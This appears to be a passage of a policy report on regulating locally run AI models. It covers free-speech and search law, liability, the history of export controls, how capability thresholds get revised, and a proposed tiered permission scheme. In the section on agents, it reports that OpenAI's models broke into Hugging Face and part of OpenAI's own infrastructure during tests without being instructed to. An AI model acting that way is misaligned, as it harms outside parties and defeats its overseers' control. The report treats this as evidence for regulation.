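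Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, replies that weights are data, and that the instructions are in the separate software that runs them. He argues that the data represent a large body of human writing that developers chose and arranged, much as an editor compiles an anthology. He says it doesn't matter that people can't read the numbers, because they can't read the pits on a CD either. He would therefore apply strict scrutiny to laws that target a language model's size, development or distribution, though he accepts that governments can sometimes pass that test when national security is at stake. He doesn't make the same argument for models of subjects such as protein folding, so his view would make a limit on specialised biology models easier to defend than a general limit on language models.

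The CD comparison answers the point about readability well but the point about communication weakly. A CD player reproduces a song that musicians recorded, whereas a language model mostly produces sentences nobody has written before. Rozenshtein has the better argument about publishing weights.

His argument is weaker support for a ban on using models. He accepts that a restriction could violate users' rights if it kept them from using a model at all, just as the government could not simply ban the sale of a video game. He thinks this rarely matters because most people use hosted models. But a lawyer with confidential files, or someone without a reliable connection, may have no acceptable substitute for a local one. A ban on running models at home would therefore be easier to challenge than conditions on publishing them.

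Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, also think the First Amendment probably does not protect weights. Even if it does, they expect courts to accept a system for approving releases that has proper procedural safeguards. In 1965 the Supreme Court required such safeguards for film censorship: a quick decision, a prompt court hearing and a burden of proof on the censor. They see administrative law as a bigger obstacle, because Congress would have to grant the power clearly and agencies may make rules too slowly to keep up with AI.

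No court has settled the constitutional question, but *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system regardless. That is good advice, because protections such as deadlines and appeals add little burden and also help developers who would lose the constitutional argument. However, it would be risky to copy the English prior approval rule that lets a homeowner build if the council misses its 42-day deadline, because a dangerous model released when an understaffed office missed a deadline could not be withdrawn.

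### Searching a home

Even if a limit on home use were constitutional, officials would have trouble checking whether people obeyed it. The Fourth Amendment generally requires American police to get a warrant before searching a home, and to get one they need good reason to expect evidence of a crime. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled that federal agents had conducted a search when they pointed a thermal camera at a house and detected heat from lamps used to grow cannabis. Police would very likely also need a warrant to use a thermal camera to look for the heat of a busy graphics card.

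Electricity records only partly solve this problem. In 2018 a federal appeals court considered smart meters in Naperville, Illinois, which recorded each home's power use every 15 minutes for the city's own utility. The court ruled that collecting the data was a search, but a reasonable one, partly because the city was not looking for crimes. A city that used the data to look for illegal AI would lose that defence, and most of the people it identified would be playing video games.

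Routine inspections face similar limits. Since 1967 a housing inspector has needed a warrant if the occupier refuses entry, though a court can issue one for a whole area without suspicion of a particular home. FCC rules require owners to make Part 15 devices available for inspection on reasonable request, but do not clearly allow an official to enter a house against the owner's wishes.

Police can often get account details and download logs from companies without entering anyone's home. This makes a download register more useful to police, but also more worrying for users. A register for only the most capable models would expose far fewer people.

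### Punishing harm afterwards

The remaining option is to let people run what they like and hold them responsible for what they do. Law-abiding users keep their privacy, and this approach works well for accidents. If a small firm's agent deletes a customer's files, the customer knows whom to sue, and the firm may have insurance.

Companies that sell or adapt models can be liable too. Gomes points to the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which makes commercial suppliers of defective software liable without proof of fault. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so a hobbyist who removes a model's safeguards and gives the result away is generally not covered. Gomes acknowledges that liability creates incentives for commercial actors but does not address non-commercial misuse.

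For deliberate crime, a legislature could add to the sentence when an offender used an AI model. American law already does something similar for identity theft, where using another person's identity in certain crimes adds two years in prison. But a longer sentence deters only people who think they may be caught:

expected penalty = chance of punishment × size of penalty

If a fraud earns £10,000 and the chance of punishment is 2%, the penalty would have to be equivalent to a loss of more than £500,000 to make the fraud unprofitable on average. Few fraudsters could pay such a fine, and a prison term that severe would be out of proportion to the crime. Raising the chance of punishment to 10% would cut the necessary penalty to £100,000. Criminologists generally find that the likelihood of being caught deters people more than the length of the sentence, so funding investigators would probably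 deter more fraud than adding a penalty for using AI.

Prosecutors would also have to prove that the offender used a model, which adds work without helping the victim. An extra penalty might make more sense for removing safeguards to commit a crime, since that is evidence of planning.

Victims still lose out when the offender is abroad, unknown or broke. In Britain, motor insurers address the same problem by paying a levy to the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which compensates people injured by uninsured or untraced drivers. A levy of £10 on each of a million graphics cards would raise £10 million, enough to pay 2,000 fraud victims £5,000 each. But it would also charge many gamers for crimes they had no part in, and would not come close to covering a serious attack on a hospital network.

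A government can rely more on punishment and compensation when it can safely wait for harm to occur before acting. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that criminals might use open models to do billions of dollars of damage through hacking, but that governments would act long before the internet collapsed. This is plausible, since hacking losses would build up in public. However, a ban at that point wouldn't remove the criminals' copies, so the government would have to rely mostly on better defences. The essay describes bioterrorism as scarier, though it offers the incompetence of most bioterrorists as some reassurance. If a model made them more competent, the first clear evidence might be an outbreak, which would be too late for a fine, a prison sentence or a ban on downloads to prevent it.

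## How are capability thresholds revised when technology moves?

If the first clear evidence that a model is dangerous might be an outbreak, a regulator has to revise its limits before anyone is harmed. In the 1990s, the United States tried to keep its technical limits on exports of fast computers and encryption up to date. In both cases, the final limits depended more on the market than on any assessment of danger.

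### Computer speed

American officials restricted exports of fast computers because other countries could use them to design weapons. They required a licence for any machine above a set speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The limit rose from 195 to 1,500 MTOPS in 1994. From January 1996, the limit depended on the buyer's country. Western Europe and Japan could buy freely, while Iran and Libya could buy almost nothing. The hardest cases were about 50 countries in between, including China, Russia, India and Israel.

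| Date announced | Civilian buyers in the middle group (MTOPS) | Military buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The civilian limit rose 27-fold in six years, which means it doubled about every 15 months.

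Apple's Power Mac G4, a home computer launched in August 1999, scored above 2,000 MTOPS. Exporters still had to notify the government before selling computers at that level to the middle group, because Congress had imposed a six-month wait before a higher notification limit could take effect. Apple used this in an advertisement that surrounded the computer with tanks and boasted that the government had classified it as a weapon. In January 2000 the notification limit rose to 6,500 MTOPS, and the G4 no longer required notification.

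According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), officials chose the August 2000 limit by asking manufacturers what they expected to sell over the next six months. The industry expected a 26,000-MTOPS computer to be widely available by early 2001, so the government set the limit slightly higher, at 28,000. Officials thought nobody could control machines sold in such numbers.

GAO judged the whole system ineffective. Buyers could link unrestricted computers into a *cluster*, and people had already built clusters from ordinary parts that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new limit. The score was also out of date. It depended heavily on a processor's clock rate and did not account for how fast the machine fetched data from memory, so real performance could differ from the score by a factor of two. Officials at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory pointed out that a cluster is harder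 to operate than to build, so the limits may still have slowed some buyers.

The auditors' most serious complaint was that nobody had worked out what the limits were protecting. Congress required the President's justification for each change to cover every military use of computers up to the new limit. A 1998 study for the Defense and Commerce departments had identified 172 such uses, 47 of them on machines between 20,000 and 28,000 MTOPS. The President's report mentioned 22 and did not assess how any of them would affect American security.

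In 1998, GAO recorded the Commerce Department's view that limits should sit above the level of equipment buyers could freely get elsewhere, since a stricter limit loses American companies sales without protecting anyone. That principle is reasonable, but officials can declare a technology uncontrollable too early. The government cited foreign availability when it raised the limits in 1996, but GAO's *Export Controls* testimony concluded that the middle group could not freely buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers.

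Separate limits for civilian and military buyers also caused trouble because exporters had to decide which kind of buyer they had. GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers* reports that in 1997 companies shipped several fast computers without a licence to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a Chinese military buyer. Congress then required exporters to notify the government of such sales in advance, and officials had ten days to object. An AI rule that depended on users' stated plans for a model would have the same weakness.

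The 2002 increase relied on another sales forecast. According to IT World Canada, the government expected computers with up to 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors to reach the market in large numbers early that year. Itanium sold far worse than forecasters had predicted.

In 2006 officials replaced MTOPS with *weighted teraflops*, which count trillions of 64-bit calculations per second. They multiplied the count by 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one operation to many numbers at once, and by 0.3 for other processors. The new limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops, which a machine without vector processors reached at 0.75 ÷ 0.3 = 2.5 trillion calculations per second. This brought the score closer to real performance, but GAO found in *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) that the government had still not fully justified the limit as the 1998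 law required.

### Encryption

With encryption, officials held the limit down for much longer. Encryption software scrambles a message using a key, which is a string of ones and zeros. An eavesdropper without the key can try every possible one, and each extra bit doubles the work:

possible keys = 2^(number of bits)

In 1992 the US government agreed to let companies export software with certain 40-bit ciphers after a quick review. Stronger products generally needed a licence from the State Department, which treated them as munitions. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many.

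In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French student, broke a message that Netscape's web browser had encrypted with a 40-bit key. It took him eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger machines. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a student in California, broke a 40-bit test message in three and a half hours.

By then the government had begun to allow 56-bit exports, but only for two years and only for companies that promised to develop *key recovery*, a way for the authorities to obtain a user's key. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, unveiled a machine that cost less than $250,000 and tested about 90 billion keys a second. It found a 56-bit key in 56 hours and could have tried every 40-bit key in 12 seconds.

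The government dropped the key recovery condition for 56-bit products at the end of 1998. In January 2000 it let companies export retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a single technical review. People could also publish encryption source code online if they told the government where it was.

Faster computers were only one reason the old limits had become unworkable. Foreign customers could buy encryption elsewhere. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. American companies had to maintain a strong version of each product for home and a weak one for abroad. The rules covered software but not printed books, so in 1997 supporters of PGP, an email encryption program, took its source code out of the country on paper and scanned it in Europe. Daniel Bernstein's free-speech lawsuit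 added to the pressure to change the rules.

An overly strict limit can also do damage that outlasts it and is hard to reverse. In 2015, researchers discovered that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using old export-grade encryption, which had remained in the software for 15 years after companies stopped needing it.

### A fixed limit or a moving one

The computer limits rose with the market, so most buyers never noticed them. The encryption limits hardly moved, and by the late 1990s they restricted products that foreign customers needed to shop online safely. An AI limit could go wrong in either of these ways.

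Suppose the best AI model anywhere scores 100 today on an invented capability scale, and the best score rises by 10 points a year. If models that run on a gaming card lag the frontier by 6 to 12 months, as Epoch AI estimates, the best of them scores 90 to 95 today. The table compares a limit fixed at today's frontier with one that follows the frontier 12 months behind, assuming the gaming-card lag stays the same.

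| | Today | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model anywhere | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 |
| Best home model | 90–95 | 100–105 | 110–115 | 120–125 |
| Fixed limit | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Moving limit | 90 | 100 | 110 | 120 |

The fixed limit affects nobody at home today, but the best home models reach it within 6 to 12 months. After three years they are 20 to 25 points above it, and nearly every leading home model of the previous two years also exceeds it. Someone who only wanted a newer model to summarise letters would need permission. Faster or slower progress would not change when home models reach today's frontier, because that depends only on how long they lag behind it.

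The moving limit avoids most of the trouble for these users. If home models trail the best models by 12 months, the best home model is always just within the limit, and if they trail by only 6, users have to wait another six months for it. But after one year the limit also permits a model as capable as today's best, and after three years it permits one 20 points better. If today's best model is too dangerous for private hands, the release of a better one doesn't make it safe.

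Improved defences are a much better reason to raise a limit than advances in frontier models. Once software companies have fixed the flaws that a model can find, a regulator could sensibly move that model to a lower tier, but raising a limit on help with biological weapons would have to wait for better protection against pathogens. Defences are harder to measure than frontier capabilities, however, because some organisations install fixes years late.

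### Revision takes longer than the lag

Any limit also takes time to write and bring into force. Between July 1999 and January 2001, American officials revised the computer limits every five to seven months, about as long as home AI models take to catch up with the frontier by Epoch AI's shortest estimate. Before that, they had left the limits unchanged for 42 months, three and a half to seven times as long as home models take to catch up.

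The SAFE AI Act draft would delay most measures by 18 months, making it much slower than the revisions of 1999 to 2001. If Congress passed it today and drew a line at today's frontier, people could run equally capable models at home 6 to 12 months before the line applied. When the line took effect, the best home models would match frontier models that do not exist yet. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs describes the bill as "built to adapt as the technology changes", but she did not explain how in her announcement.

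Hashim and colleagues report that the draft would let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, require companies to keep the growth of their models' capabilities within set bounds. This might give regulators longer to revise a limit, because home models follow frontier models and would probably slow down with them. The effect would be weaker if foreign developers did not slow down too.

### How AI laws provide for updates

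In the EU, the Commission can change the AI Act's 10²⁵ threshold by a *delegated act*, a rule that the legislature has empowered it to make. The European Parliament and the member states' Council then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. The objection period can therefore last six months, which is as long as the shorter estimate of the lag, and drafting takes additional months. The Commission does not appear to have used this power to move the threshold.

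The Commission would also have to decide whether to raise or lower the threshold. The Act mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change. Better algorithms support lowering the threshold, since developers can get the same ability from less compute. But companies that cross the threshold as training gets cheaper will want the Commission to raise it.

California's law leaves the decision to the legislature. The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, and its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. Nobody has yet changed the 10²⁶ threshold through this process. An annual report followed by a new bill could easily take longer than the lag, but the legislature can debate the evidence in public.

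California has been quicker to propose new powers. According to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a blog post for risk managers, the state published recommendations on 18 November that included state-set baseline safety standards. None of the recommendations is law yet. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write in *Trust but Verify* that officials may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, or leave the public exposed if they wait. They see California's reporting duties as a way to collect evidence in the meantime.

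The most inventive method came from the Biden administration's Commerce Department in January 2025. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), a guide by the law firm Perkins Coie, explains that the rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That was about double the compute used to train the most advanced models of the time. Open-weight models were exempt, as was any closed model trained with less compute than it would take to match the best open-weight model.

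The second exemption raised the threshold as open-weight models improved, without anyone having to amend the rule. If a developer published an open-weight model that would take 3 × 10²⁶ operations to match, closed models trained with less than that would no longer need a licence. If a company trained an open-weight model further and kept the result closed, the rule covered the new version only if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of the total, whichever was higher.

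Setting the threshold at the level of the best open-weight model was a sensible way to avoid restricting what everyone could already download. But the threshold could only go up, because nobody can withdraw published weights, and whoever published the best open-weight model (today, Moonshot) would in effect set it. For an allowance covering private users, the method would achieve nothing, because people at home run open-weight models and the limit would never exclude any of those models.

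On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

### Narrowing an allowance

A regulator can easily widen an allowance, since people can download newly permitted models right away. Narrowing it is much harder, because a ban makes existing copies illegal without removing them.

This is a reason to start with a lower limit, but only if the regulator will learn something by waiting. Suppose a six-month delay costs 100,000 users £50 each, £5 million in total. If permitting the model now carries a one-in-1,000 chance of a £10 billion disaster, the expected loss is £10 million, and waiting is worthwhile if six months of testing would reveal the danger. If the chance is one in 10,000, the expected loss is £1 million and the regulator should permit the model now.

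English planning law makes narrowing permission-free rights fairer to owners. If an owner loses a permitted development right at short notice and the council then refuses permission, compensation covers wasted spending and any fall in the value of the land. To remove a finished, lawful building, a council has to make a discontinuance order, get a minister to confirm it and compensate the owner.

Compensation for AI users would be affordable. A downloaded model usually costs nothing, so the main loss would be on hardware. If 100,000 people had each spent $2,500 on a graphics card, and the card kept 80% of its value for games and smaller models, compensating them for the other 20% would cost 100,000 × $2,500 × 0.2 = $50 million. The payment might make people less resentful of the change. But it couldn't buy back the models the way Australia bought back and melted down about 650,000 guns in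 1996 and 1997, because someone who hands in a model file may have another copy.

Protecting existing use is also riskier for AI than for buildings, because a user who may keep a model can copy it for a friend in minutes, whereas letting an owner keep a house extension doesn't create more extensions. Advance notice causes a similar problem. A year's warning is fair to someone planning an extension, but a year's warning before a model became illegal would mostly prompt people to download it soon. A regulator would do better to stop distribution at once and give existing users time to switch.

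### Sunsets, reviews and emergency powers

A *sunset clause* makes a rule expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. This is meant to force a fresh decision but often doesn't. The Export Administration Act, the law behind the computer limits, lapsed in 1994, and presidents used emergency powers to keep the controls in force for most of the next 24 years. English ministers made the office conversion right permanent before the main research on its effects had appeared.

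Sunset clauses are especially risky for restrictions on AI models. If a limit on downloads lapsed for even a week because Congress was too busy to renew it, people could download the models and keep them after the limit was restored. A sunset clause is safer for an intrusive enforcement power, such as a register of who has downloaded which models, because officials can start a new register later if they need one.

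Scheduled reviews are gentler, but someone has to do them. The 1998 law required a justification every time the President changed the computer limits, yet the defence agency responsible for the section on military uses told GAO it had no resources for its own review. It reused the 1998 study, whose researchers had said they lacked the information to judge which countries could make use of such computers. A yearly review of AI limits would also let home models advance by a whole lag or more between decisions. A better approach would be to start a review whenever a model small enough for home hardware passes a test of dangerous skills, and keep the yearly review as a backstop.

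Emergency powers, such as the halting orders in the SAFE draft, are the only method clearly faster than the lag. The Bureau of AI post says the current proposals do not define what evidence would trigger a shutdown. This is a fair criticism, since a vague trigger makes panic and political misuse more likely.

For local models, such a power is useful mainly before the weights are released. Moonshot and Z.ai held back the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 for roughly two weeks, and government testers could learn a good deal in that time. An American order would not have bound either company, but it could have required Hugging Face to keep the files off its site until testing finished.

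## What might a tiered scheme look like, and where would it fail?

Once testers have finished with a model, someone has to decide what people may do with it. Several published proposals would sort models by danger, but they mostly concern what developers may release. None sets a threshold below which people could run a model at home without permission.

### Proposals that come close

Özcan and colleagues propose that the safer a developer can show a model to be, the more openly the developer could release it. Most models would stay free to download. Above certain thresholds, a developer could give the weights only to researchers with verified credentials, as UK Biobank does with health data, or let outsiders use the model in a closed environment without receiving the weights. Some models might be too dangerous for any of these arrangements, and developers would have to keep them private.

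The best argument for this plan is that developers now follow no common standard. In May 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The same month, the Chinese developer DeepSeek updated its open-weight R1, which scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure weapons risk, so R1 may have been less dangerous, but no shared rule required anyone to test it for that risk.

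The plan's weak point is giving the weights to vetted researchers, because a single leaked copy would undo the restriction on access. If 500 researchers held the weights and each had an independent 0.1% chance of leaking them in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 39%. A closed environment avoids this, but people using it are not running the model on their own machines. The plan also leaves safety institutes to set the thresholds, so users can't tell which models would stay permission-free.

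*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal with no named author, would have federal agencies publish a scale of hazard levels within six months, with required safeguards for each level. The proposal draws on the US Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities, which are based on how far the harm from an accident could spread, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's four biosafety levels for laboratories that handle microbes. The AI scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and federal examiners would work inside the leading companies to check the safeguards.

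A common scale would let officials with classified knowledge of weapons set the levels, which private developers can't do well alone. But biosafety levels depend on containment, such as the airlocks and guarded door of a level 4 laboratory. A published model has no such barriers, and an examiner inside the company can't see what happens to the weights after release. The framework does not mention open weights.

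An earlier version of the idea, from Future of Life Institute (2023), tied its third safety level to 10²⁶ FLOP of compute and described it as covering systems that make catastrophic misuse substantially more likely than search engines or textbooks do. A national authority would have had to approve the developer's safety plan. Some governments and large companies now support graded scrutiny too. National Technical Committee 260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), a Chinese standards document, includes principles for grading AI risks, and Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) argues that outside scrutiny should increase with risk.

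The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* contains the proposal most favourable to home users. American developers want an exemption from competition law so they can cooperate on security. In return, they would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, provided each model first passed an independent risk evaluation. People would get a steady supply of tested models, and businesses could plan around the releases instead of relying on Chinese models.

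The main objection is that the bargain gives the largest companies a legal privilege, and a company that doesn't want the privilege has no obligations under it. A schedule could also pressure evaluators to pass a model that customers were expecting. Even so, this plan addresses a problem that the others don't, since an allowance is of little use if nobody publishes good models that fit within it.

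### Rules on models or rules on uses

A different approach is to regulate how people use AI rather than the models themselves. The same model can summarise letters or write fraudulent ones, and only the second use is harmful. A law against fraud also doesn't need rewriting every time models improve. Truth on the Market supports a version of this approach aimed at the companies that provide access to models. It cites Anthropic's discovery that three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude models. That is an average of nearly 700 exchanges per account, a pattern that the provider can see but a regulator can't.

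The example also shows why the approach works less well for local AI. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, from the research organisation GovAI, groups current safeguards into five kinds: filtering the training data, further training the model to behave safely, monitoring its use, controlling access, and evaluating it before deployment. Only filtering and evaluation still help once people have downloaded the weights, and both have to happen before the weights are published.

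Rules on models restrict everyone in order to stop a few, and they may also be harder to defend in an American court. Truth on the Market points out that a president who tried to ban a free model file under emergency economic powers would face the statute's exemption for informational materials. Courts relied on that exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok.

Legislators can choose more than one approach. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) suggests that the country may need both a crime of misusing models for harm and a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. The MPs also list weak safeguards for "irreversible release" among ten gaps in British policy. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* would spread security duties across developers, hosting companies, businesses that offer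 AI products, and users, with each responsible for the systems it controls.

Rules on use suit frequent, recoverable harms but would come too late for a biological attack. A scheme for home users therefore needs both rules on use and restrictions that apply earlier.

### An illustrative scheme

The scheme in the table is an original illustration, with invented numbers to make the cases concrete. It rates capability and effects on other people on separate scales, and the higher result determines the tier.

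| Tier | Capability test | Limit on effects on others | Main control point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Free private use | A cheap general test finds the model too weak to need tests of dangerous skills | Serves up to 10 people, and a person approves every outside action | The developer, who submits the model for grading |
| 2. Free use with standing conditions | Full tests find little added help with serious attacks | Serves up to 1,000 people, or acts unattended within set accounts and spending limits | Online services that the model connects to |
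| 3. Notification, with prior approval if needed | The model gives real help to a skilled attacker, but defences can limit the damage | Serves more than 1,000 people, or acts unattended without those limits | The operator and any company that houses the machine |
| 4. Individual permission | The model could help an amateur cause mass deaths or shut down essential services | Controls something whose failure could kill many people, such as a power grid | The developer before publication, and download sites |

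As with radio devices under Part 15, the regulator would test the product and leave most users alone. It would test each model with the safeguards removed and publish the grade. To save money, it could follow the order in *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template from METR, which evaluates AI models. The template starts with low-cost tests of general ability and leaves tests for specific hazards until later. The capability thresholds would stay fixed until defences improved, however capable the best models became.

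Tier 2 users would have to keep strangers off the machine, keep a record of what the model does on outside systems, be able to stop it, and give anyone it affects a way to complain. They would not have to tell anyone they were running the model.

In tier 3, the operator would notify the regulator and could start after 28 days unless the regulator called for prior approval. If it did, the regulator could examine only the security of users' data, the handling of abuse, the limits on what the model can reach, and the means of shutting it down. Drafters of such a list have to consider people who aren't there to object, such as the future residents of converted English offices, because the first checks on those conversions left out room size and daylight. In tier 4, the regulator's silence would never count as approval.

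### Four cases

The scheme gives these results for four users. The second and fourth are assumed to run the same kind of model as the first.

| Case | Capability | Effects | What the user must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hobbyist runs a 30-billion-parameter model offline | Tier 1 or 2 | Tier 1 | Nothing, or meet the standing conditions |
| A clinic's 12 staff use a model to summarise records | Tier 1 or 2 | Tier 2 | Meet the standing conditions |
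| A club serves a large open-weight model to 5,000 people | Probably tier 3 | Tier 3 | Notify the regulator and wait |
| An agent runs overnight with internet access | Tier 1 or 2 | Tier 2 or 3 | Depends on what the agent can reach |

**The hobbyist** gets the clearest answer. The model runs on a good gaming card and has no other users. Even if the full tests put it in tier 2, the standing conditions require little more than a password on the computer. This answer holds for today's models of that size, but a later one could score high enough on the hacking tests to reach tier 3.

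The grade describes the model as its developer published it. If a hobbyist trains it further on specialist texts about viruses, the altered copy may provide information that the original could not, and no official will test that copy. Image generators that can produce abuse images would also be in tier 1, so criminal law would have to deal with that misuse.

**The clinic** is allowed to go ahead, but the scheme does little to protect its patients. Suppose the model writes 200 summaries a day and 1% leave out something important, such as an allergy. That is 500 bad summaries over 250 working days. If doctors check the summaries against the original records and catch 90% of the bad ones, 50 still get through, and none of the standing conditions requires doctors to check.

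Counting the clinic's 8,000 patients as people served would move it to tier 3, where the regulator would look at data security and abuse but still not at accuracy. A general scheme should leave the accuracy of medical summaries to health regulators, who know much more about safe record-keeping than an AI regulator would and can apply the same standard whether the model runs in the clinic or in a data centre. If the scheme added duties only for local models, some clinics would probably send their records to a cloud service to avoid the paperwork.

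**The club** fits tier 3 well. It has a name, officers and user accounts, so it can answer questions and block a member who abuses the service. If notification takes £5,000 worth of volunteers' time, it costs £1 per member. The model's capability also puts it in tier 3 if it resembles GLM-5.3, which built working attacks on Firefox.

The limit of 1,000 people is easy to avoid, though. The club could split into five branches of 1,000 members, each just within tier 2 on effects, unless the law counted everyone who used the same server. The capability grade would still require notification, but a lone member who rented a server and ran the model privately could ignore that duty with little risk of discovery. Riskier users could then skip the paperwork that the club had to complete, even though someone in the club can at least notice abuse. Notification should therefore be quick and cheap, or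 people will have a reason to avoid the safer arrangement.

**The agent** is the hardest case. If it can only sort its owner's email and pay bills up to £50, tier 2 seems right. If it can open new accounts, run programs on other computers and spend freely, it belongs in tier 3. Many agents will fall in between, since even an agent limited to one email account can send a thousand strangers a false message.

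The tier should depend on what an agent can technically reach rather than on its owner's instructions. During tests in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, although OpenAI had not told them to attack it. They also compromised part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Those models were far more capable than one that runs on a gaming card, but weaker models can also go beyond their instructions. An owner may misjudge what an agent can reach as badly as OpenAI did.

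Small risks also add up across agents. Suppose each agent takes 1,000 actions a day and one action in 10,000 harms someone. One agent would then cause harm about once every ten days, which hardly justifies requiring a permit, but 100,000 agents would together cause harm 10,000 times a day. Reviewing each agent would be impractical. Standing conditions for all of them, together with defences at banks and email companies, would do more good.

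### The liberty objection

Someone who cares most about liberty would reject tiers 3 and 4. On this view, arithmetic on a person's own computer harms nobody, and the state should have evidence about what that person has done before requiring them to apply for permission. A permission system also tends to grow. People blame officials when a permitted model causes a disaster but not when the rules prevent useful work, so officials have reason to keep lowering the threshold.

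On the economic half of the objection, Truth on the Market argues that banning open-weight models would give a few American companies a "legally protected moat". A permission tier could also favour large firms, because its costs would be harder for small ones to bear. If a thorough test costs £200,000, a start-up with £1 million would spend a fifth of its money on it, while a company with annual revenue of £10 billion would spend only 0.002% of that revenue.

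The scheme can address part of this. Most home users would never have to apply for anything, and a rule would protect that freedom better than the current absence of one. The government could pay for the tests, which would cost £10 million a year for 50 models at £200,000 each. Duties can also vary with the size of the developer. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the FRONTIER Act as introduced in July required transparency and incident reports from any developer that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also required a published safety framework and a yearly audit from companies with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, adds that only "very large" developers had to hire a licensed outside verifier. Small developers' models would still need to be tested, however,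 because they can be just as dangerous.

The objection still holds in part, because free tests would not remove the advantage of companies that keep their models closed. A regulator will find it easier to approve a model that its developer can still switch off, so tier 4 would favour hosted services even if every official acted fairly. The Manhattan Institute's scheduled releases might offset some of this advantage, but only for models that pass their evaluations.

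The objection also holds against one use of tier 3. Thousands of people already have the weights of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. Requiring them to notify a regulator would burden honest users and put their names on a list, while criminals would not comply. A better scheme would drop notification for private use of models that are already public, and keep it for people who serve those models to others or let the models act unattended.

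### The catastrophe objection

The opposite criticism is that the scheme is too permissive, because one catastrophic misuse could outweigh the convenience of millions of users. In *Check Before Launch*, Sexton (2026) argues for mandatory vetting of frontier models before release, as the United States already requires for other products that can affect many people's health and safety. He accepts that catastrophic effects such as AI-assisted bioweapons are still theoretical, but says the capabilities are already real, especially in hacking. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports, told Senate leaders in September that the most advanced systems pose "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks". They asked for binding government standards and independent audits.

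The arithmetic behind this view is sound. If 10 million people each gain £100 a year from running models at home, the total benefit is £1 billion. A pandemic that cost £10 trillion would cancel it out if home use raised the yearly chance of one by just 1 in 10,000:

£1 billion ÷ £10 trillion = 1 in 10,000

However, the calculation should use the *increase* in the chance, which differs greatly between models. A model that gives an amateur no more help than a textbook adds almost nothing to the chance, so banning it would give up the benefit for very little safety. For a model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, an increase of 1 in 1,000 would mean an expected loss of £10 billion a year, ten times the benefit. The critic's argument holds for that model, so the scheme puts it in tier 4.

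This reply depends on the tests being reliable, and the critic still has a strong case on that point. Suppose a regulator grades 50 models a year, two of them belong in tier 4, and the tests miss 10% of such models. The regulator would then wrongly clear about one every five years, and could not recall it. Better prompting or new tools might also reveal a dangerous skill after release. The regulator could allow for these errors by setting the line well below the level it considers dangerous, though this would hold back some harmless models. That seems justified for biology, where a mistake could be worst.

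The critic can also point out that tier 4 would not bind a developer in another country. An agreement between governments on what developers may publish would help, if they could reach one. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee is collecting evidence on how Britain could help secure a global convention on AI safety in 2027, when it holds the G20 presidency.
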